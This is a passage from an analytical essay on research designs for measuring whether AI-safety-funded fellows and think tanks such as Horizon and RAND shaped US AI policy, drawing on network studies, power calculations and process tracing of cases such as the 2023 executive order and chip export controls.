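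The exception for government bodies doesn't show that Horizon's neutrality makes it more influential. Horizon also refuses to take policy positions, but it is a private nonprofit. In addition, the ties in the health data passed along information, while Horizon's ties provide salaries and staff.

Ingold and Leifeld (2016), in *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation*, compared collaborative and adversarial policy networks, some that make decisions and others that carry them out. They found that formal authority and network position both help explain which organisations others name as influential. A study of AI policy would therefore need to record formal roles as well as ties. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee can call a hearing whether or not they have ties to a think tank, and a model that left out the chair's authority might attribute the effects of that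 authority to the ties.

Both studies measure organisations' reputation for influence, which may differ from their actual influence. People may call a central organisation influential because they often see it at meetings, even if it has not changed any decisions. Reputation also depends partly on whom the researcher asks. *Who Steals my Purse Steals Trash* used data on 117 American and 126 German organisations involved in labour policy in the 1980s. It tested whether organisations agreed more about who was influential if they were of a similar type, had a similar standing or communicated closely, and found some support for two of these three ideas.

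In AI policy, a survey of organisations' reputations taken after October 2023 would partly reflect Politico's coverage. Reputation is still worth recording, because insiders know about phone calls and private drafts that no public record mentions, and because officials may return an organisation's calls sooner if they believe it is powerful. A survey should ask for an example of a decision the organisation changed, so that someone can check it.

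Some researchers treat centrality itself as influence, without using a survey. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) maps citations among about 2 million policy documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. It measures a think tank's influence by how often other think tanks cite it and by its eigenvector centrality. Think tanks that cited more science scored higher. These measures are useful evidence of whose work other analysts read, but an analyst can cite a report to reject it, and a citation from another think tank doesn't show that any official acted differently.

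### Congressional offices that share staff

*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) is the most relevant study of Congress. It tests whether members who had employed the same aide behaved more alike than their circumstances would predict. It uses employment records for House members' personal staff, rather than reputation, and covers the seven congresses from 1997 to 2010. Two members had a tie if the same person had worked for both during the current congress or the previous two.

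Their model was:

*y* = *ρWy* + *Xβ* + *ε*

Here *y* is each member's legislative effectiveness or voting score, and *Wy* is the average score of the members who share staff with that member. *X* holds other characteristics, such as party and the district's presidential vote in the voting model, or seniority and committee posts in the effectiveness model. The number of interest is *ρ*. If it is 0.04, a one-point rise in *Wy* goes with a rise of about 0.04 in the member's own score.

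The effectiveness score reflects how many bills a member sponsors, how important they are and how far they get. Montgomery and Nyhan ran each model twice, once with ties through senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, and once with policy staff added. They then ran placebo tests on ties that should have had no effect. One set was through lower-level staff who had little say over legislation, and another was through senior staff who moved between the two offices only in a later congress.

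| Score | Staff who form the tie | *ρ* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Senior | 0.043 | 0.010 to 0.096 |
| Effectiveness | Senior and policy | 0.013 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
| Voting | Senior | −0.003 | −0.029 to 0.020 |
| Voting | Senior and policy | 0.028 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| Effectiveness, placebo | Lower-level | −0.016 | −0.070 to 0.027 |
| Effectiveness, placebo | Future senior | 0.027 | −0.033 to 0.071 |
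| Voting, placebo | Lower-level | 0.006 | −0.016 to 0.067 |

Two of the four main estimates are reliably above zero, and both are small. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior staff matter more for advancing bills and policy staff matter more for the hundreds of routine votes. That is plausible, but they did not firmly predict beforehand which staff would matter for which outcome.

The placebo tests are only partial evidence against homophily. None of the three estimates is reliably different from zero, but the interval for future senior staff includes 0.043, and the interval for lower-level staff in the voting model includes 0.028, so the placebo ties could have "effects" as large as the real ones. Montgomery and Nyhan conclude that the similarity in voting comes at least partly from staff and members who already agreed.

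Their results apply to fellows only indirectly. They counted people with "fellow" in their job title as policy staff, but a fellow who serves in one office and then joins a think tank creates no tie between members. Even among senior and policy staff, only 12% held such a job for two or more members. The study also leaves out the Senate and all committee staff, so it misses most of the placements that Bordelon described.

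State legislatures offer a useful comparison because members there have less control over who works for them. Landgrave (2026), in *Do State Legislative Staffer Networks Influence Roll-call Voting?*, studied the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, where several legislators share one aide. Central personnel departments assign the aides and move most of them to new legislators every year or two. Landgrave checked whether each possible pair of legislators voted the same way on each bill. Pairs who shared an aide were not consistently more likely to agree, and in some versions of the analysis they agreed less.

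Landgrave attributes the difference from Congress to the aides' jobs. State aides have less time to build expertise, since at least 38% of them are new each legislative session, compared with 20% turnover among personal staff in the US House. They are also expected to keep each legislator's business confidential. Another possible reason is that members of Congress pick their own staff, so the similarity Montgomery and Nyhan found may come more from hiring than from staff influence. The assignments in the three states also weren't random. In Arizona and New Mexico, pairs of legislators who would later share an aide already voted differently from other pairs. The state results therefore weaken the case for staff influence without refuting it.

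Host offices choose their fellows, so in this respect they are more like Congress than Arizona. A finding that Horizon's hosts vote alike would need the same placebo tests.

### What donors gained in a field experiment

*What is access?* (2017), by Anne Binderkrantz and Helene Helboe Pedersen, defines access as getting past a gatekeeper into a political arena. Getting an appointment from a senator's scheduler counts as access, but emailing the senator does not. Researchers often study access, partly because it is practical to measure. *Rethinking Interest Group Access* (2025), an ECPR conference panel that Binderkrantz co-chaired, described it as an intermediate goal that makes influence easier and is often easier to measure than power.

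The clearest causal evidence on access comes from an experiment with campaign donors. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices to request meetings with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The offices all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill to ban the chemical. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email that described the attendees as "active political donors". The emails to the other two offices called them "concerned constituents".

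| Who agreed to meet | Told they were donors | Told they were constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. A study that recorded only whether a meeting took place would have missed this effect. Access also varies among fellows. They no longer need a scheduler to let them into the office, but gatekeepers inside it can still limit whom they reach. A fellow who briefs the senator every week has much better access than one who drafts replies to letters, although a map would show the same tie for both.

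The experiment is good evidence that money can buy access, but it provides almost no evidence on whether access changes policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. Several of the offices that cosponsored had ignored both emails. With so few cosponsors, a fairly large effect of the meetings could have gone undetected, so the experiment shouldn't be cited as proof that access is harmless.

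*The Hollow Core* (1993), an older and much larger study, found no one in the middle of the four policy networks it examined. John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury interviewed 776 lobbyists and other representatives in agriculture, energy, health and labour policy, and mapped who knew whom among the best-known figures in each field. Allies clustered around the edge, and no person or organisation was in a position to mediate between the opposing sides.

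A map of AI safety with Horizon or its funder in the middle looks very different, perhaps because of whom it includes. The nine-node example contains only Open Philanthropy, its grantees and Horizon's hosts. If Meta, IBM, civil rights groups and the investors who oppose regulation were added, the middle might be empty here too. That would count against the idea that one network controls AI policy, but it wouldn't show that Horizon lacked influence, because an organisation can matter a great deal to its allies without any contact with their opponents.

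### Fellows as a subsidy to allies

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already share. Legislators have more goals than time and staff to pursue them, so when a lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and draft text, an ally does more work on a shared goal. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is persuasion. Much of the dispute over fellows assumes instead that they matter only if they change a legislator's mind.

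A fellow fits this theory closely. Suppose an office's policy staff spend 5 of their 100 hours a week on AI. A full-time fellow who works only on AI adds 40 hours, which brings the total to 45 if everyone else carries on as before, or 40 if the office moves its own staff to other subjects. In either case, the office could do more work on AI without any change in the member's views.

In both cases, the member may introduce a bill that nobody in the office would otherwise have had time to write. That counts as influence because a decision changed. Heinrich's spokesperson could still be right that the senator decides policy, even if the fellowship affects how much policy the office produces.

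But the host office directs a fellow's work, whereas a lobbyist can stop helping when an ally turns to another subject. Horizon pays its fellows regardless of what the office assigns them, so the office may use the subsidy for goals the funder doesn't share. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, who worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, may be an example. A funder can still influence the overall direction of the work by paying for people trained in AI rather than, say, housing.

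The three accounts predict different things:

| If a fellow brings | Meetings and attendance | Amount of AI work | Positions and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | More | No change | No change |
| A subsidy | Possibly more | More, in support of existing goals | Little change |
| Persuasion | Possibly more | May rise or fall | Move towards the fellow's views |

Studies of votes alone would therefore miss most of a subsidy's effect. Persuasion would also be hard to detect in votes, because party and district already explain most voting. In Montgomery and Nyhan's models, all the explanatory variables together accounted for at least 88% of the variation in members' voting scores.

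### Why host offices might differ anyway

Homophily can make offices that host fellows differ from other offices even if the fellows have no effect. Horizon's fellows decide where to apply, and someone who worries about dangerous AI will probably prefer an office that shares the worry.

Offices also choose fellows who fit their plans. While Senator Banks had a Horizon fellow, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China, according to the Washington Examiner. His chip export bill came later. This order of events is consistent with influence, but an office already worried about Chinese access to American chips would have had good reason both to take a technology fellow and to write the letters. It would help to know what Banks had said about chips before the fellow arrived and what the fellow worked on.

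Funders also choose grantees who may already agree with them. Open Philanthropy paid for Paul Scharre's work at CNAS, and he later called for licensing advanced AI. The grant may have changed his views, or Open Philanthropy may have chosen him because he was already moving toward that position. A researcher could compare what he published before and after the grant. Even if his views didn't change, the grant may have subsidized his advocacy by giving him more time for it.

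Kim and colleagues found that House and Senate committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber, and right-leaning ones when Republicans did. Control of a chamber usually changes for reasons unrelated to think tank reports, so this pattern suggests that politicians choose the experts who suit them, at least when deciding whom to cite.

Finally, one event can cause both the ties and the decisions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shortly before Horizon's first fellows were working in Congress. Offices suddenly wanted both to bring in people who understood AI and to introduce AI bills. Comparing host offices with other offices in the same months removes any effect that ChatGPT had on all of them equally. But offices with seats on the relevant committees probably reacted more strongly in both ways, and the comparison doesn't correct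 for that.

### Decisions that never reach a vote

Votes also don't measure agenda-setting, the process that determines which problems politicians consider. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that keeping an issue from being discussed can be as much an exercise of power as winning a vote on it. Raji was describing agenda-setting when she complained that speculative dangers would crowd out present harms. If she was right, a researcher might find no vote on privacy to study.

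The best interview evidence on agenda-setting in AI policy concerns companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, which happens when regulation serves an industry at the public's expense. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

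These figures show which channels experts think about, not how often each one works. An expert who mentions agenda-setting once counts the same as one who has watched a company remove an item from a hearing. The interviews make it harder to attribute what Congress discusses to the safety network alone. If companies also shape the agenda, a study that tracks only fellows could credit fellows with changes that companies caused, or miss the fellows' effect because company lobbying cancelled it out.

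Offices could make agenda-setting easier to study by writing down their plans. Before a fellow arrives, the legislative director could list what the office intends to do on AI over the next year and rank the problems it considers most serious. A researcher would keep the list sealed until the fellowship ended and then compare it with what the office did. Offices without fellows would need to make similar lists, since plans also change for reasons unrelated to fellows. The lists would also record ideas that an office later dropped, which otherwise only its staff would know about.

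### Designs that could separate the explanations

Surveying fellows and narrowly rejected applicants before the decision and again a year later could show whether the programme changes its fellows' views on AI. To test whether fellows change what their host offices do, the best comparison is with offices whose offers fellows turned down. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so there should be more of these offices than hosts. Like the hosts, they wanted a fellow and had room for one, which removes much of the selection bias. Some would remain because fellows may prefer the office that is keenest to act on AI. Horizon could avoid this by asking fellows who have no preference between two offers to toss a coin. Horizon would have to share its records of offers, perhaps with names removed.

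A researcher can also follow the same offices before and after a change in their resources. This usually fails in studies of congressional staffing because such changes affect a whole chamber at once, leaving no unaffected offices for comparison, as LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains. The article uses a rare exception from 1995, when the House abolished legislative service organisations, which let groups of members pool money for shared staff. Members who had led these groups lost staff that their colleagues had never had, so the two could be compared. But Republicans had just taken control of the House, so Democratic leaders of these groups lost the extra staff and the majority at the same time, which complicates the comparison.

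A fellow's departure is a useful test because the programme mostly fixes the end date, so the timing usually has little to do with how the office's interest in AI is developing. If the office's AI work falls back when the fellow leaves, the fellow was probably providing labour. If it continues at the higher level and the office hasn't hired the fellow or a replacement, the staff may have learned something or changed their priorities. The start date is less useful because the office chose to take a fellow then. Comparing offices that hosted in 2024 with those that first hosted in 2026 partly solves this problem, since both groups eventually wanted a fellow.

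Researchers can test a fellow's influence by looking at the host office's work on unrelated topics. A fellow who works only on AI shouldn't affect an office's record on fisheries. If host offices start introducing more bills on every subject, the likely cause is an ambitious member or an extra staff member, and researchers shouldn't credit the fellow's views on AI. Similarly, any rise in Senator Young's AI activity while he hosted a biosecurity fellow probably had a cause other than the fellow. Researchers can also use Montgomery and Nyhan's test of future ties by looking at the offices that will host fellows next year. If those offices are already unusually active on AI, part of the gap between host offices and others existed before any fellow arrived.

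### Why 15 host offices are too few

Even a well-designed study could fail because there are so few fellows. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices. If each served a different member, 520 of Congress's 535 voting members would be left for comparison. Suppose 10% of members would sponsor an AI safety bill without a fellow.

A common target is 80% power, meaning that if a gap of a given size exists, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest gap that meets this target is roughly:

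2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p* is the base rate and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hosts and other offices. Here that comes to 2.8 × √(0.09 × (1/15 + 1/520)), or 0.22. The hosts' rate would have to be about 32%, more than three times the rate elsewhere, before the study could be expected to notice.

The formula is optimistic for such a small group. If 52 of the other 520 members sponsored a bill, at least five of the 15 hosts would have to sponsor it for the gap to be significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. For an 80% chance of that, the hosts' true rate would have to be about 41%, a gap of 31 points. If fellows doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, which would be impressive, the test would detect the effect only about one time in six.

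Adding more comparison offices wouldn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 15 hosts. Even with an unlimited number of comparison offices, the simple formula would still give about 22 points. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 120 host offices. If some members hosted more than one of the 15 fellows, the study would have fewer than 15 host offices.

The better comparison group reduces the distortion from selection but gives a less precise answer. If 30 offices made offers and lost, and 25% of offices keen enough to make an offer would sponsor a bill anyway, the smallest detectable gap rises to about 38 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be much use.

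A more sensitive outcome would help more than extra comparison offices. Sponsorship is a yes-or-no outcome, and most members never sponsor an AI bill, while the number of AI questions, letters and amendments can vary a good deal between offices. With 15 hosts and 520 other offices, the smallest difference a study could detect in that number is about 0.73 standard deviations. If an office's earlier and later activity have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for earlier activity lowers the detectable difference to about 0.44. That is still a moderately large effect, but adding a full-time specialist to an office that had none could plausibly produce it.

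Researchers could also pool fellows from Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS over several years. About 30 congressional fellows now work on AI at a time, so reaching 120 host offices might take five or six years if few offices hosted repeatedly. Researchers could then estimate how hosting an AI fellow affects an office, whoever funds the fellow. To find out whether Horizon's fellows have a different effect, they would have to split the sample by programme, which would make the groups small again.

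## Following a tie to a particular bill, order or rule

Even with enough host offices, a statistical comparison would describe offices on average, not show whether one fellow or think tank changed a particular law. Process tracing addresses that question by checking whether the fellow or think tank held the idea, whether it reached whoever was drafting, whether the drafter used it, and whether the text would have been the same anyway.

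### Four tests of a causal claim

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts tests of evidence by whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish the claim. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. A hoop test can eliminate a claim but not confirm it, a smoking-gun test can confirm a claim but not eliminate it, and a doubly decisive test can do both. Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog stays quiet on the night a racehorse disappears. The dog's silence is a straw in the wind because it suggests that the dog knew the visitor but doesn't prove who the visitor was.

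The table applies the tests to an invented claim that a fellow wrote the clause in a senator's bill requiring AI companies to report large training runs. The percentages are also invented, and are for a researcher who initially thinks the claim is 20% likely.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
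|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The fellow had called for such reports in an essay | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | The fellow worked in the office when the clause first appeared | 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Smoking gun | An email in which the fellow sends the legislative director the clause in its final wording | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | A complete version history in which the clause first appears in the fellow's edits | 99% | 1% | 96% | 0.3% |

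The last two columns come from Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

If the researcher looks for the evidence and doesn't find it, the same rule applies to the chances of not finding it. Collier's original version treated the two questions as yes or no, but a 2019 addendum recommends Bayesian methods, which treat them as matters of degree. It also notes that rival explanations can both be true. For example, a senator might have proposed a bill because of a company's testimony and let a fellow write half of it.

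The strength of a test depends on what the researcher assumes. Mahoney notes that if there is serious doubt about a hoop test or a smoking gun, it becomes a straw in the wind. Several straws in the wind can together make a good case, but not if they all come from the same newspaper article. Even the version history shows only who typed the clause, and if the senator had asked for it, another aide would probably have written something similar.

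### Alstott's proposal and the licensing framework

On April 19, 2023, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed his licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and told them it was "not a RAND report". *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted the proposal's aim, to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI.

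The same three words appear in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned, undated paper that is probably the proposal or a version of it. The paper describes a federal request for comment from April 2023 as recent, which fits the date of the email. But the three-word phrase is common in arms control, so the match is only weak evidence.

The paper proposed licences at three stages. A company would need one to gather a large number of advanced chips, for example more than 1,000, another to start a training run just beyond the largest at the time, and a third to release the finished model. Requirements would be lighter for a company that let people use a model through a website than for one that published the model itself, which others could then alter.

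In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The framework shared the paper's idea of a licence but little of its design. It also covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which were not in the paper, and omitted the paper's separate licence for gathering chips.

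The senators had also heard that idea in public, at a May 2023 Judiciary subcommittee hearing that Blumenthal chaired. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked there for "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability level, according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*. Vice traced the related idea of a new regulatory agency to an OpenAI researcher's suggestion that April. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I* lists the merits of licensing among the hearing's main topics. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reported.

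Opponents at the time blamed Altman. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, argued that licensing would raise costs, hinder competition and help China catch up. It also noted that Senator Lindsey Graham had suggested a similar idea at another Judiciary hearing. The framework can therefore be explained without any private email, though Alstott may still have had some influence, because staff who had read his proposal might have been readier to listen to Altman.

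Two hoop tests could settle part of the question. The first is whether any of the roughly 40 congressional staff with whom Alstott said he had shared the proposal worked for Blumenthal or Hawley. If none did, that rules out the direct route from his proposal to the framework, but no list of the 40 seems to be public. The second is whether the Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office arrived before the framework was finished. If not, the fellow didn't help to write it. The fellow was there by October, when Politico's article appeared, but the article gave no start date.

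The office's refusal to say whether the fellow was working on licensing is weak evidence, since offices often refuse to discuss junior staff. For now, the evidence for the claims about Alstott and the fellow is only suggestive.

Congress never enacted the framework. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft whose main provisions, as described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, also did not include licensing. The draft relied on independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

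### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, is much better documented, because RAND acknowledged it. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Jason Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner.

How much RAND contributed is in dispute. Ted Cruz summarised the competing accounts in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported in December 2023 that Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contained the reporting rules. Matheny had a reason to overstate RAND's role, since he was talking to employees who would like to hear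 that their work mattered, and the spokesperson, who was answering questions about a donor, had a reason to understate it.

Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified on September 19, 2023, and his recommendations are public. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for considerably more than the order delivered:

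| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Operators of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for huge computations | Required reports on large clusters, and told the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Required developers above 10²⁶ operations to report their security measures |
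| Independent assessors must review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report their own safety test results, with no power to hold models back |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic genetic material must check their customers | Relied on a screening framework for purchases made with federal research money |
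| Sellers must screen longer sequences for danger | Relied on the same framework |

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but often called for a report where he wanted a requirement. The shared figure of 10²⁶ operations suggests a connection more strongly, though anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest models of the day might have chosen it. Alstott testified before the order was issued, but if RAND was already helping the White House in September, his testimony may partly reflect a draft he had seen.

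The legal basis for the reporting rules is a better clue. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the government had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries, and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, so requiring companies to report continuously was unusual. The unsigned licensing paper had proposed using the same section of the law to make companies report on powerful AI hardware, and perhaps on training, and called this a "novel, though credible" use.

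If Alstott wrote the paper, RAND staff had suggested an unusual legal route about six months before the White House took it. That would be strong but not conclusive evidence that RAND shaped the reporting rules, because White House lawyers could have thought of the route themselves. They knew the Act well, since the government had used it to obtain masks and ventilators during the pandemic. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo divides oversight into the same three categories as the licensing paper, "AI Hardware", "AI Creation" and "AI Proliferation", so by then the scheme had spread among analysts.

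RAND's own statements pass a smoking-gun test for the claim that it helped with the order, but no public evidence passes that test for the larger claim that the order would have lacked reporting rules without RAND. The White House had many reasons to consult RAND, which runs four research centres for the government and employed Matheny and Alstott, who had both recently worked on technology policy at the White House. The White House had also obtained voluntary commitments on safety testing from leading AI companies that summer.

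The link from Open Philanthropy to RAND's advice is weaker still. On March 8, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* that the government consider regulating AI and tracking the hardware used for it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million the following month, so that gift can't have produced his position. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny used the money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The money could therefore have paid for more work on ideas he already held, which is the subsidy Hall and Deardorff described.

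Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. Most of the drafting must have been over by then. Cruz's letter made the ties look closer than they were. It called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and listed Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic nine months after he had left.

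The reporting rules lasted about a year. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, and it proposed a detailed regulation that September but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. RAND had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted, that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation.

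### Ben Buchanan and chip export controls

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published records of Ben Buchanan's White House assignment. They concern his employment, not the drafting of any rule. The newspaper relied on Semafor for its account of his part in restricting chip exports to China. Semafor had called him "one of the key architects".

That description is credible, and Buchanan didn't dispute it in his reply. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Buchanan was in the White House when the Commerce Department issued its main chip rules in October 2022, so he passes a hoop test for involvement in them. Matheny, who had brought him in from CSET, had left about four months earlier, so a claim that Matheny oversaw the final decision would fail one.

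But Open Philanthropy influenced the controls through Buchanan only if the money it gave CSET changed what he wanted. No document seems to show that he would have opposed the controls, or cared less about them, if CSET had had a different donor. The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also pointed out that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 to defend the controls. That letter came more than two years after the main rules, so it shows that Anthropic supported the policy but can't show that Anthropic caused it.

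Export controls had strong support independent of AI safety funders. The first Trump administration restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. The Commerce Department said that the 2022 rules aimed to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for purposes that threatened national security. In December 2022 it added Chinese AI chip companies with ties to the military to its list of restricted buyers. Officials who worried about Chinese weapons had good reason to want such rules, even if they had never thought about an AI system escaping human control.

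Both explanations may be right, because people worried about China could have ensured that controls were imposed while Buchanan influenced the details. For example, the 2022 rules restricted chips partly based on how fast they exchange data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one AI model. That speed also matters for military supercomputers, so this detail alone doesn't show whose influence it reflects. A researcher would need to know who proposed the limit and what the Commerce Department's draft said before Buchanan commented on it.

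The Examiner wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". This is true of the last Biden rule, from January 2025, which extended licensing to much of the world. The administration dropped it that May and later allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. But it kept other controls on China, so part of the policy that Buchanan worked on has survived.

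### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025, would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, but no public record seems to link the fellow to the bill, and the office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked.

The newspaper reports that the fellow was in the office at the time of the letters about Nvidia, but doesn't say whether the fellow was still there when the office wrote the bill. The claim therefore hasn't yet passed even the basic hoop test of dates. A fellow who had left could still have influenced the bill through earlier work, but that would be harder to show.

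Two other Horizon fellows worked on export controls elsewhere in government, but that is weak evidence at best about what happened in Banks's office. Banks was already well known as a critic of China when he joined the Senate in January 2025. The bill's main argument, that American buyers should come first, also suited a Republican senator better than it did a movement worried about catastrophe. Altman disagreed with its premise, saying that a lack of advanced chips wasn't currently holding American companies back.

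The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final act in December 2025. It doesn't seem to have become law since. So even if the fellow wrote every word, the work influenced what the Senate considered without changing what chip companies had to do.

### Records that would decide these cases

It makes sense to begin with dates, because they are cheap to check and can eliminate a claim before anyone spends months on interviews. Senate Form 41.6 should show when the fellows in Blumenthal's and Banks's offices started and left. After that, the most useful records would be:

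- **Drafts with tracked changes.** For the executive order, these would include whatever RAND sent and the White House versions from just before and just after. A provision that first appears in RAND's text is much better evidence than one that resembles RAND's testimony.
- **Emails and their attachments.** Alstott's messages to congressional staff would show who received the proposal. The original file should also reveal whether he wrote the unsigned paper.
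- **Calendars and visitor logs.** Cruz asked RAND for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), but no answer seems to be public. The Biden White House published logs of its visitors, though these leave out phone and video calls.
- **Work plans and task lists.** A plan from before a fellow arrived could show that the office already meant to write the bill. Cruz also asked RAND to name staff who had received pay from another organisation, which would help to identify fellows there.
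- **Rejected proposals.** If RAND suggested ten provisions and the White House used two, a list of only the two would exaggerate its influence.
- **Interviews with staff on both sides.** Researchers should question the people who offered text and the people who received it separately, and ask each what would have happened otherwise. They should also talk to staff who opposed the measure, because those staff may remember who kept pushing for it.

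Many of these records will stay closed for years. Agencies can usually withhold recent drafts from freedom of information requests because they reveal internal deliberation. The public can't request records of the Biden White House under that law until January 2030, and some confidential advice may stay closed until 2037. Senate committees generally keep their records closed for at least 20 years, and a senator's office papers belong to the senator. Interviews are therefore the best evidence available soon, and researchers should do them while people still remember who suggested what.
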